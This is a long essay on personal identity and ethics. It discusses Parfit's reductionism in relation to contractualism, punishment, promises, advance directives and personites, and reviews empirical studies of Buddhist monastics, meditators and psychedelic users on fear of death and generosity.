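In *On What Matters*, Parfit changed Scanlon's theory by letting people combine their objections. Suikkanen thinks this removes the conflict, because the patient and the two successors together bear burdens of 30 under P, which outweigh Ann's 20 regardless of who is identical to whom. Parfit's stated reason for the change was unrelated to identity. He imagined a man called Blue and a group of others who will all die at 30 unless we help. We can let Blue live to 70 or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. Blue would lose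 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first, so Scanlon's original theory favours Blue. Parfit thought we should give everyone the 5 years, which shares the years more fairly and also adds more in total if there are more than seven others.

Parfit also defended the Kantian principle that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Suppose I am stranded on one rock and five people on another, and a rescuer who is nearer to me can reach only one rock. Parfit thought I could rationally will that rescuers always save the larger number, although I would die. Suikkanen finds no conflict with reductionism here, because my interest in surviving enters the argument only as a possible objection, which Parfit argues is too weak. Reductionism would have helped Parfit explain why it is weak. Suikkanen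 suggests that Parfit left reductionism out because he wanted to persuade Kantians and contractualists, who believe in the separateness of persons. Parfit himself appealed to that idea in one passage of the book.

So contractualists and Kantians can accept reductionism, but Parfit's way of doing it gives up the limit on pooling burdens, which is what many people valued in contractualism. They may be able to keep that limit, because Suikkanen's unanswerable questions come up when a person divides, which doesn't happen in real life. In actual lives, one person will almost always bear all the burdens in question, and a reductionist can agree that this person exists and is entitled to object.

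## Punishment, promises and moral standing across a life

A reductionist can agree that an old man on trial is the same person as the youth who committed the crime. Parfit thought this might settle less than it seems to, and in his 1973 essay on later selves he asked whether guilt and promises keep their full force after most of a person's psychological links to the past have gone.

### The convict as accomplice

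Locke held that people are answerable only for what they can remember doing. He saw no difference between punishing someone for forgotten acts and creating that person to be miserable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid objected with the story of an old general, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general has forgotten the theft. Locke's theory implies that the general both is and is not the boy who stole the apples.

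Overlapping chains of memory remove the contradiction by making the general and the boy one person, but they leave open how much punishment the general still deserves for stealing the apples. Parfit suggested that the weaker a convict's connections to himself at the time of the crime, the less punishment he deserves, and perhaps none if they are very weak. He assumed that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible that it matters less, just as most people think they owe less to remote cousins than to close relatives.

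The law often punishes people less if mental illness diminished their responsibility. Parfit wanted to extend this idea to people who were never ill, by treating a later self like a sane accomplice. A man who lent the getaway car deserves less punishment than the man who fired the gun. Just as an accomplice's punishment depends on how far he was involved, a convict's would depend on how closely he is now connected to himself at the time of the crime. Forgetting the crime would not be enough to reduce what he deserves. Changes in his character seem more relevant, and their cause would matter. Connections usually weaken over time, so this could be one justification for laws that bar prosecution after a certain number of years. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty.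 Parfit thought he might no longer deserve punishment.

Other reasons for locking someone up would be unaffected. Whether a convict needs reforming, or is too dangerous to release, depends on what he is like today. Deterrence depends on whether people tempted to commit crimes care about their later selves. If they do, the threat of punishing those selves may stop them, even if the punishment would be undeserved.

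The comparison with an accomplice shows that desert can come in degrees without mental illness, but an accomplice deserves less because he did less, whereas the convict, if he is the same person, did all of it. People may also want to go easy on the prizewinner because he has become a good man and regrets what he did, and a believer in souls can accept that explanation. To separate the effect of reform from that of weak connections, suppose that a violent racist loses his old beliefs and friends and forgets most of his youth, but becomes an equally violent member of a religious sect. His connections to his earlier crimes are weak, yet few people would want to reduce his sentence for those crimes. This suggests that much of the appeal of Parfit's proposal comes from reform, not weak connections.

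Parfit said only that his view of persons makes the proposal more plausible than it would otherwise be. People can consistently think that later selves deserve punishment for what earlier selves did while denying that children deserve it for their parents' crimes, because the two relations differ in other ways. He also considered that if identity involves less than people think, desert might matter less even for a crime committed yesterday. He didn't pursue this, and remarked that a change of view about what causes people's choices would threaten desert more than a change of view about identity.

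### The Russian and his wife

Parfit thought his view gave some support to the idea that a promise binds less when the person who made it has changed a great deal. A promise can more easily allow for changes in the person who receives it. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise you that I will help your children. It is less clear that I can promise on behalf of my own later selves, if I can bind only myself.

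His main example is a young Russian of the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

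In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. Ordinarily, someone who has received a promise can release the other person from it, unless something clouds his judgement. A smoker who has made a friend promise not to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one. But the husband is calm and has thought about it. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit says, it must be because she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married. She may feel that she has obligations to both men, and that her husband cannot excuse her for being disloyal to the younger one. She may also find it hard to say whether she loves her husband, until she realises that she loves the man he used to be.

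If she thinks of the young man as a separate self, she owes the promise to him, and only he could release her. He can't, because a man who wanted to release her would no longer be that self. If she thinks of her husband as one man who has changed his mind, he can release her now. Parfit thought the first description might express more of the truth, but he again denied that reductionists must accept it. Speaking of "successive selves" can be just a way of saying that connections have weakened, and whether the weakening matters morally is a further question.

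The young man in the example doesn't own the land yet, so if the middle-aged man who inherits it is a different self for moral purposes, the document gives away somebody else's property. The more separate the two men are, the stronger the wife's reason not to let the older man cancel the promise, but the weaker the younger man's right to decide what happens to the estate. Her loyalty makes sense if the young man is separate enough to be betrayed but close enough to have a say over his successor's land. A reductionist can say this, since connectedness comes in degrees, but then it is no longer obvious that the younger man's wishes should prevail.

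### Who decides for a patient with dementia

Advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide for themselves, raise the same problem. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people the student knew. She enjoyed peanut-butter sandwiches, painted much the same picture over and over, and read mysteries by skipping around at random. Dworkin asked whether doctors should treat her for pneumonia if she had once signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed after becoming demented.

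Dworkin thought following the document would respect both Margo's autonomy and her interests. He said people have experiential interests, in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain, and critical interests, in living the kind of life they think is good. Margo still has pleasant days, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. The woman who signed the document could, and she may have thought years of dementia would spoil it. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo, such as compassion, but he thought treating her would violate her autonomy.

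The American law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should base their decisions on the patient as she is now. Margo enjoys her life and has no wish to die, and she can't remember or understand the values she would be dying for. People who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like, and they can't change their minds once they find out. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives an overall shape. In earlier work she had used Parfit's ideas to ask why a competent person's wishes should govern a later patient who has so little psychological connection to that person.

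Parfit's view weakens the claims of the woman who signed. The Russian's wife promised to do something herself, but this woman asked doctors to let someone else die, if Margo now counts as someone else. Dworkin's argument is stronger if Margo is the same person. Her document is then like the smoker's request about cigarettes, because her earlier competent choice stands until she competently withdraws it, which she can no longer do. People who think each of us is a living animal can agree that she is the same individual and still side with Dresser, because having signed a document doesn't show that it should override one's present interests.

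If Margo is only loosely connected to her earlier self, neither side is completely right. The document has less authority over her, but she might still have reason to respect her earlier self's wishes, as people respect a dead parent's. It is hard to believe, though, that she should die for those wishes while she is enjoying herself. The two sides have less to argue about when it comes to pain, since an instruction to withhold painkillers from a demented patient would have almost no authority on either view.

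### How strongly someone is tied to their future

Margo also seems to have less to lose by dying than a healthy woman of her age. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) offers an explanation that doesn't depend only on how good her remaining years would be. He thinks the badness of a death depends on the victim's "time-relative interest" in living on, which is roughly the value of the future they would have had, reduced if they are only weakly tied to that future when they die.

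The discount can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose an infant who dies would have had 80 good years, and the strength of its ties to those years is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A woman of thirty who dies would have had 50 good years, with ties of 0.6. The infant loses more years, but after the discount its loss is 80 × 0.1 = 8 and the woman's is 50 × 0.6 = 30. This fits the common view that death is worse for a young adult than for a newborn, and McMahan uses the account to defend later abortions, when the fetus may already be conscious.

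McMahan supports the discount with a case about a cure. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you a long and happy life, but you would lose all your memories and your character would change completely. Many people doubt that they would have strong selfish reasons to accept it, even though it offers a much better future. McMahan thinks you would survive the treatment, because we are embodied minds who last as long as enough of our brains can still produce consciousness, but you would have weaker reason to care about that future.

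The account is harder to apply when an act causes harm later. A fetus is barely connected to the adult it will become, so a surgeon who damages its legs affects hardly any present interest. But that adult will have a strong interest in walking. McMahan therefore counts people's later interests as well as those they have at the time of the act. Otherwise the injury would hardly matter, which is absurd. Counting later interests also means that weak connections excuse less than they first seem to. The discount still applies to death because death prevents the later interests from ever existing.

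For Margo, the account implies that death would be a smaller loss than it would have been before her illness, because her ties to next year are weaker. That makes it easier to follow her document, but it doesn't explain why anyone should, since the woman who signed it was also only weakly tied to the patient Margo has become.

A view like this could also apply well beyond deathbeds. Nulty (2026), in *Temporal Integration and the Basis of Moral Equality*, denies that all people have equal moral status, partly because some have a much more robust self extended over time and feel more strongly connected to their futures. This is a reason to be careful about what we take these ties to measure. Someone who lives for the present may lose less of what she now cares about if she dies, but it would be strange if kicking her were less wrong, since her weaker tie to the future doesn't make the kick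 hurt less.

### The parts of a life that end too soon

All of these claims depend only on the idea that connectedness comes in degrees, which any reductionist accepts, and a moral premise that some reductionists reject. A more disturbing problem arises for anyone who also believes that a person is spread out over time as a road is spread out over space, with a different part at each moment. The part of your life from age twenty to thirty is then as real as the middle ten miles of the road. It thinks and feels, and Relation R connects its stages. It differs from a person mainly in leaving out other stages that Relation R connects to it. Johnston calls such shorter things personites.

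*Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk, 2022) uses a trip to Budapest to illustrate the trouble. Mark plans to spend three months there, and first takes a month-long course in Hungarian so that he can talk to people. He hates the course but enjoys the trip, and decides the course was worth it. The personites that end between the course and the trip get only the course. Nobody thinks Mark may force other people to do a month's unpleasant work so that he can have a nicer holiday, but he seems to be doing something similar to these personites.

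This matters only if personites have interests that count morally. Johnston's main argument that they do goes as follows.

1. Persons have moral status, so others must take their interests into account.
2. Moral status depends on what a thing is like in itself, not on what surrounds it.
3. For every personite, there could be a person exactly like it in itself, whose life simply ended where the personite does.
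4. So personites have moral status too.

The second step appeals to something most people believe. They came to reject racism partly because they saw that beings who are alike in themselves deserve like treatment. In The ORB's *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*, an interview with Johnston, he describes how much of ordinary life would then be wrong. We should change as little as possible, because change brings some personites to an end. We should make no sacrifices for our own future or for other people, because many personites would pay and get nothing back. We should avoid long commitments, which would burden personites that did not exist when we made them. (A personite of the young smoker that ends before he falls ill, on the other hand, does very well out of cigarettes.)

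Punishment becomes a problem even when the convict remembers everything. In *The personite problem remains*, Noonan (2025) imagines that Bill commits a serious crime and later receives a fair punishment. A personite called Ben, who came into existence between the crime and the punishment, seems to remember the crime in detail and suffers the punishment for it. Parfit worried that a convict might have changed too much to deserve his sentence, but Ben's existence would be a problem even if Bill hadn't changed at all.

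Johnston concludes that personites can't exist. He thinks this also means giving up naturalism, here the view that human beings are not radically different from the other physical things that science studies. If persons are just connected series of physical and mental events, he argues, it is arbitrary to accept that the whole series exists but deny that the shorter ones do. It would be remarkable if evolution had led us to notice exactly the series that exist. He accepts that the evidence doesn't refute naturalism, but he thinks that when the evidence doesn't settle an urgent practical question, people may choose the answer that lets them go on living ethically.

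That seems a weak reason to believe something about what we are made of. A reductionist can more easily reject the view about time, holding that people consist of bodies and mental events while denying that every stretch of a life is another thinking thing. Parfit compared persons to nations, and few people think that France contains a second country that lasted only from 1900 to 1950. Johnston will ask why the line between persons and personites falls where it does. A Buddhist who regards persons as conventional can say that people drew it themselves by naming one and not the other. This would remind Johnston of the societies that gave full standing only to people like themselves.

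### Ethics with personites in it

Kowalczyk thinks that the argument from likeness proves too much. The part of Tibbles the cat that includes everything but the tail is exactly like a possible cat that never had a tail. If anything just like a cat in itself must be a cat, this part is a second cat, and leaving out single whiskers gives us a great many more. Most people would say that a part of a cat isn't a further cat. Similarly, a part of someone with moral status need not have its own moral status.

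This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but a personite that suffers through Hungarian and ends before Budapest seems to lose something by not counting, while a tailless part of a cat doesn't seem to lose anything by not counting as a cat. Kowalczyk therefore adds that ethics could survive even if personites do count. We usually say that a benefit compensates for a burden only if the same person gets both. We could say instead that it compensates to the extent that Relation R connects the moments when they occur. Mark in Budapest is strongly connected to Mark in the classroom, so the trip compensates for the course, no matter how many overlapping things took the course. Promises would likewise bind later stages that are suitably connected to the stage that made them.

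Johnston objects that this treats personites worse than persons, because a person receives the reward himself, while a personite's reward goes to someone else. Kowalczyk answers that the same can happen to persons. If surgeons divided a patient into two people, a benefit to one of them could make up for a burden the patient bore before the operation, even though the patient may be neither of them. This answer will appeal to people who already agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but not to those who think that only a benefit to the sufferer can make up for the pain, since the personite's benefit still goes to someone else.

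Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by changing what "I" refers to. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, says Johnston's argument succeeds if persons are long series of stages but fails if each of us is a single momentary stage. Such a stage has a future through its relations to later stages. Montminy and Russo (2024), in *On the Moral Problems Raised by the Existence of Personites*, think Johnston is mistaken about which things primarily suffer and receive compensation. On their account, a personite's stage in the classroom can count as compensated because a later stage of Mark enjoys Budapest.

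Noonan replies that this works only by using the relation that unites a person, even for a personite, and that we need an explanation of why this relation alone matters morally. He suggests a harder case than Mark's. A father makes his seven-year-old daughter do homework that will help her get a good job at twenty-one. She has no wishes about her career, so a personite that ends on her eighth birthday can't have any either. That personite does the homework, and it is hard to see how it gains anything.

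Someone who cares only about experiences can answer more simply that there is one bored child and one experience of boredom, however many things share it. Johnston admits that a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain can escape the problem, but he finds that view of the good repellent. Kowalczyk thinks Johnston exaggerates how much we would have to give up. Knowledge could still be good, attacking people could still be wrong, and equality could still matter, as long as none of this depended on how stages are grouped into persons.

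### Why persons should matter more

In *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, Register (2023) asks why people think persons are special. The usual answer is that persons can reason, feel and care. But if personites exist, they share our thoughts and feelings while they last, and perhaps our brains and the top halves of our bodies do too. Mental abilities then can't distinguish the person from these other things.

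Register proposes that persons matter because they are what our self-concern is about. When you stub your toe, you mind because it is part of you. When you dread a speech next week, you take the person at the lectern to be you, and when you are angry about an old insult, you take yourself to have been there. These attitudes pick out something with a body, a past and a future. They don't pick out a personite that ends at midnight, because you don't fear midnight as your death. You couldn't easily change this, since you can't be terrified of dying tonight while looking forward to your holiday next month. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) gives a related answer, that people's beliefs about themselves help determine where they begin and end.

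This explains why Mark can learn Hungarian with a clear conscience, since none of his concern is for the personite that misses the trip. It is less clear that something's suffering counts only if it is the object of self-concern. Newborns and many animals suffer without any attitude to their futures, and Noonan could ask the same question about a dog on a diet. Register suggests that pain and fear play a similar role in simpler creatures, but pain alone doesn't determine whether its subject ends tonight or in ten years.

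A person's concern for their future can also change over a lifetime, and Register accepts that this might sometimes divide a life. Suppose I don't now care what happens to me after I develop severe dementia, but I will care at sixty. When I am sixty, there may then be two beings with moral status where I am. Only one of them would survive into dementia, and their interests might conflict. If Margo's life was like this, Dworkin and Dresser were each defending the interests of a real being. Doctors would still have to decide whether to treat her pneumonia, and only the Margo who has dementia could still enjoy her life if they did.

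## Whether denying the self changes how people act and feel

Buddhists and Parfit both expected that people who stopped believing in a lasting self would fear death less and care more about others. Parfit noticed both changes in himself when he gave up that belief. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) describes Buddhist ethics as an attempt to end egoism by ending the sense of self. One philosopher's account of his own feelings isn't much evidence, and a religion can be wrong about its own benefits. But researchers can test the prediction by comparing what people believe about the self with how they feel about dying and how much they would give up for a stranger.

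### Fear of death among Tibetan monastics

*Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, including Garfield, 2018) compared monastics in training at two Tibetan monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. The researchers also asked thirty senior monastic scholars how a good Buddhist should answer some of the study's questions.

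People first rated how connected they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different in personality, beliefs and goals) to 100 (exactly the same). They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they had an unchanging core self. A checklist of reasons not to fear death included "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway".

People then reported in a questionnaire what would frighten them about dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items measured fear of self-annihilation, such as fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

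Finally, some groups imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. A single dose of medicine could either give them six more months or go to a stranger with the same disease. They chose who should get it if it gave the stranger one extra month, then two, and so on up to more than five years. The last column of the table gives the share who would keep the medicine in every case.

| Group | Connected to future self (0–100) | Has an unchanging core self (1–7) | Uses no-self to cope with death | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would never give up the medicine |
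|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | No data |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | No data |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
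| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | No data | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | No data |

The monastics denied the self more firmly than anyone else, as the researchers had expected. But contrary to the researchers' predictions, they were also by far the most afraid of losing it, and the least willing to give up six months of life for a stranger, even if the stranger would gain more than five years.

The monastics feared the destruction of the self much more than other people did, although Buddhists think nobody needs to fear it. But their total scores on the fear-of-death questionnaire were about the same as those of most other groups, and differed clearly only from those of the Hindus and the scholars' ideal.

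Some of the answers about belief look more like doctrine than prediction. All sixty monastics who rated their connectedness gave 0 for five years ahead, though many of them presumably expected to still be Buddhists with some of the same aims. Two-thirds of the Hindus also ticked the no-self reason for not fearing death, but they believed in an unchanging core almost as strongly as the Americans did, so they may have understood that reason differently. But the monastics did not simply recite doctrine throughout, or their fear scores would have been close to the scholars' ideal.

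The lay Buddhists may be a better test of belief alone, since their lives differ less from other people's than monastics' lives do. They believed much less in a core self than the Americans did, but their fear of self-annihilation was not significantly different. In these groups, believing there is no self seems to have made little difference to that fear.

### Why the doctrine did not help

These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the fear questionnaire alone had 300 monastics from two monasteries, and the medicine question gave a result in the same direction. A lack of hope for an afterlife doesn't explain the monastics' fear of death either, since they believed in one at least as strongly as the other religious groups did.

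The monastics may have answered the medicine question more honestly than everyone else, or they may have thought that a monastic would do more good with six months than a random stranger would with five years. Nichols and colleagues could not rule out either explanation, and suggest making the recipient a fellow Buddhist and also studying real behaviour. The choice in this study was hypothetical. Nobody asked the lay Buddhists this question, so the result might reflect monastic life, the circumstances of Tibetan exiles in India, or something else the monastics had in common.

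Nichols and colleagues explain both results by appealing to memory. When you remember your first kiss, it seems to you that you were there, however much you have changed since. They quote the autobiography of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who came home to find his mother's bones in a heap of rags and was overcome with grief. He would have denied that any self had lasted from that day until he told the story, but he told it as something that had happened to him. The researchers think the monastics still have this feeling of lasting through a lifetime, and that their training has removed only the belief that a self survives into the next life. Death would then end the only self the monastics really believe in, whereas Christians and Hindus expect a soul to go on.

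This explains well why the doctrine failed to reduce fear, but not why the monastics were more afraid than nonreligious Americans, many of whom also expect death to be the end of them. Perhaps the monastics answered as unenlightened people, which is how they saw themselves. Their tradition teaches that such people cling to the self and dread losing it, and learning this may have made the monastics readier to notice or admit their own dread. This is only a guess, but it would fit the gap between their answers and those of the scholars, who were describing how a *good* Buddhist should feel.

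A distinction from Buddhist philosophy might also explain the failure. *Philosophical self-grasping* is belief in a self based on a religious or philosophical theory, and argument can remove it. *Innate self-grasping* is the instinctive sense of being a self, which only prolonged meditation is supposed to remove. The man in Candrakīrti's story who looks for an elephant and forgets the snake has dealt only with the first kind. None of the monastics in the study was a long-term meditator, although *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that they meditated every day.

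So a Buddhist can fairly say that the study tested people who had learned the theory but had not yet finished the practice. This distinction is older than the study and wasn't invented to explain its results. But if fear itself counts as proof that a person still has innate self-grasping, then no frightened meditator could ever be evidence against the Buddhist prediction. Researchers need a way to tell whether a person's sense of self has changed without relying on fear as the sign.

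Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *Positive death attitudes and psychological well-being* reports that practising Buddhists had fairly positive attitudes to death, and that those with more positive attitudes scored higher on prosocial virtues. It surveyed only Buddhists, so it cannot show whether they fear death less than other people do.

### Experiments on the future self

Monastics differ from other people in many ways besides their beliefs. An experimenter can avoid this problem by taking similar people and changing what some of them believe.

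In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) studied 134 students who were about to graduate. Some read that graduation radically changes the characteristics that make you who you are, and others read that those characteristics stay the same. They then chose between a $120 gift card next week and a larger one in a year, knowing that one student would win a card they had chosen. Students who read that they would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others. The passage accounted for about 4% of the variation in their choices, which is a small effect.

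One explanation is that people who expect to change don't know what they will want next year. To test this, Bartels and Urminsky ran a similar experiment with 118 young adults and let some of them put off choosing the card's shop until the card became usable. This made people more willing to wait, but the effect of the passage was just as large, so uncertainty about future tastes was probably not the cause.

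In a third experiment, 97 students read the same mixed evidence about whether identity is stable. Some then judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would stay the same over the next year, and the rest judged how easily they could think of ten. The students asked about ten reasons thought it would be harder, and they felt slightly less connected to their future selves, at 4.29 on a six-point scale compared with 4.71. They were also less patient, treating a dollar in a year's time as worth 48 cents today, compared with 65 cents for the other group. When they imagined buying a laptop whose price was falling, they chose to buy it 1.8 months earlier on average than the other group did.

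These results suggest that people discount their future more when they feel less connected to it. But Bartels and Urminsky mention that Shane Frederick had earlier looked for a correlation between connectedness and patience and found none. The experiments were also fairly small, and some results only modestly exceeded the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In these experiments, caring less about the future self left more for the present self. Whether other people benefit may depend on who would get the money instead of the future self. *Selfless giving* (Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, 2013) reports four studies in which people who expected to change more gave more to others. Three involved real decisions about donating to charity, and the other asked about sharing with loved ones. Chicago Booth's *Feeling generous thank your future self* describes people dividing $155 between their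 future selves and someone they had listed earlier. When they felt more connected to the other person than to their future selves, they gave that person $10 to $20 more than they kept.

The medicine question also involved a choice between a stranger and a future self, since the six months at stake would begin six months later. If weak connectedness makes people generous with their future, the monastics should have given the medicine away more readily than anyone, but they kept it. One possible reason is that the experiments changed what people expected their own characters to be like in the near future, while the monastics were stating a view about what selves are. Another is that giving away a gift card is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half of the time you have left.

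Nichols and colleagues say that beliefs about the persistence of the self also affect judgements about punishment, citing work by Hannah Tierney and colleagues and by Mott. That would fit Parfit's view of the old convict, but an experiment would have to separate weak connections to an earlier self from reform. The example of the violent racist who joins a sect does this.

### Losing the sense of self through meditation

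The monastics accepted a doctrine, and the students briefly accepted a paragraph about personality, but both groups may have felt as much like lasting selves as before. A person can also lose the sense of self without accepting the doctrine, as when a drug removes it for an hour in someone who has never heard of Buddhism. Training differs from both because it is meant to change a person's everyday experience. Ihalainen and colleagues note that Yoga has separate words for *samādhi*, a deep absorption from which the meditator returns, and *kaivalya*, a lasting release from identifying with one's thoughts.

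*Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of whether brief mindfulness exercises affect the fear of death. Psychologists who later cited the trial say the training reduced people's stated fear. That is encouraging, but brief exercises are not what Buddhists mean by removing innate self-grasping, and mindfulness can calm people about many things besides death.

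A laboratory in Haifa has looked for a response to death in people's brain activity, instead of relying on what they report. Volunteers see a word, then repeated pictures of either their own face or a stranger's, and then a blend of the two faces. The brain normally reacts to the change of picture about a quarter of a second later. In ordinary volunteers, this reaction disappeared when their own face followed a word about death, but not when the word was unpleasant but unrelated to death or the face was a stranger's. The researchers call this a sign of death denial, as if the brain treated death as something that happens only to other people.

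*Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) reports that the reaction did not disappear in 38 experienced meditators. Those who showed it more strongly tended to describe more pleasant experiences of their sense of self dissolving. This is the best evidence so far that long practice is associated with a different response to one's own death, and that the sense of self is involved. But the evidence is only correlational, and people who are at ease with death may be more likely to take up meditation and to enjoy losing their sense of self. Where the reaction does disappear, that may also mean something other than denial.

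The evidence on generosity is weaker. Schweitzer, Trautwein and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality*, say a growing number of studies support a link between meditation and helpful attitudes, but nobody had shown that a change in the sense of self was responsible. They compared 44 long-term meditators with 52 non-meditators. The meditators had spent three weeks learning to dissolve the felt boundary between themselves and the world on request, and the researchers measured how much their brain activity changed when they did so.

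The meditators recognised emotions in faces faster and were less biased towards their own group, but they did not report more empathy or compassion. Skill at dissolving the boundary did not predict better results on any of the tests, none of which involved giving anything away. Those whose brain activity changed most were worse at recognising negative emotions such as fear and sadness. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that these people felt less threatened by others. That could be true, but someone who misses the fear in a friend's face is also less likely to help. Only 33 meditators completed the second brain scan, fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

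Losing the fear of death may not make people more generous, contrary to what Buddhists predict. Puvia, Simione and colleagues (2026), in *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, reminded 24 long-term Sufi meditators in Iran and 31 non-meditators that they would die. The Sufis were less anxious afterwards. On a test of automatic attitudes, the non-meditators shifted towards favouring other people's interests, but the Sufis did not. Psychologists call this shift the Scrooge effect, and some think it happens because being good protects people from the fear of death. If so, a person who stops fearing death loses one motive for kindness. The study was small and had no comparison group that was not reminded of death.

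### Psychedelics

People who take psychedelics often say they have become less afraid of dying. *Embracing change* (David, Berkovich-Ohana and Dor-Ziderman, 2025) compared 54 experienced users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, with 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic. The users had taken ayahuasca an average of 56 times. On a yes-or-no version of the fear questionnaire that the monastics answered, they agreed with about 10% of the statements, compared with about 40% for the non-users. They also reported less anxiety about death and avoided reminders of it less.

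David and colleagues found that accepting impermanence, meaning feeling at ease with the fact that everything changes, explained part of the users' lower fear. Merely being *aware* that everything changes explained none of it. That would fit the monastics, who had no doubt studied impermanence for years without necessarily being at ease with it. The users also believed more strongly that consciousness survives death, but this did not explain their lower fear, and neither did their personalities or their mindfulness.

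Loss of the sense of self seems to be at most a small part of the explanation. Users who had experienced this loss more strongly during ceremonies accepted impermanence more, but the correlation was weak, at 0.32 for a typical experience and 0.26 for the strongest one. Even at 0.32, differences in these experiences would account for only about a tenth of the differences in acceptance. The study also compared people at a single time, so it cannot show that ayahuasca made anyone less afraid. Visions of death are common with ayahuasca, so people who are terrified of dying may avoid it or not go back after their first ceremony.

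The same laboratory then gave its face test to fifty ayahuasca users, probably including many of the same people. Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (2025), in *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, expected them to respond like the meditators. They responded like ordinary volunteers, although they reported less fear than either group. Their responses did not depend on how strongly they had lost their sense of self during ceremonies. So people can sincerely say they are less afraid of death while a fast, automatic response to it stays the same.

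This might mean that the users had changed only on the surface. But Dor-Ziderman and colleagues found that their brain measure was unrelated to the fear or anxiety the users reported, so the measure may have little to do with fear as people feel it. Users whose responses showed more "denial" were also more satisfied with their lives, though this could be chance, since the researchers tested several correlations.

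Some clinical studies have found less fear of death after treatment with psychedelics, but Dor-Ziderman and colleagues point out that a rigorous study by Ross and colleagues found no effect on death anxiety. Most of the other evidence comes from online surveys, some of which asked only one question about death. A controlled trial that separately measured patients' fear of death, their beliefs about the self and their loss of the sense of self could show which changes first.

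### Whether the doctrine is true

Even if the monastics had been perfectly calm about death, a believer in souls could have replied that many false beliefs are comforting. The Sufis were less anxious than their neighbours, and their tradition describes death as a wedding night on which they are united with God. Buddhists who deny the self probably wouldn't take this as evidence for God. The monastics' fear doesn't show that there is a self either, since people can dread losing something they never had. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* similarly distinguishes whether it is rational to be less attached to the self from whether this would console anyone.

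The experiments on patience show more directly that students' choices depended on what they believed, whether or not it was true. Bartels and Urminsky influenced students with two passages that contradicted each other about what graduation does to people, so at most one of the passages can have been right.

Long experience of meditation doesn't settle the question either. *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life* (Mattiussi and Tressoldi, 2026) reports interviews with 45 long-term meditators. The most common view, held by 40% of them, was that consciousness survives the death of the body. Many had concluded this from experiencing awareness in meditation as something lasting and non-physical. Vasubandhu might be right that nothing in them lasts, but he would have to argue for it, since their experience had led them to the opposite conclusion.

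The findings bear more directly on another Buddhist claim, that clinging to a self causes fear and selfishness. This claim could be true or false whether or not there is a self. Testing it properly would mean following people from before they began to meditate until many years later, with a comparison group, and recording what they gave to others as well as what they said they would give.
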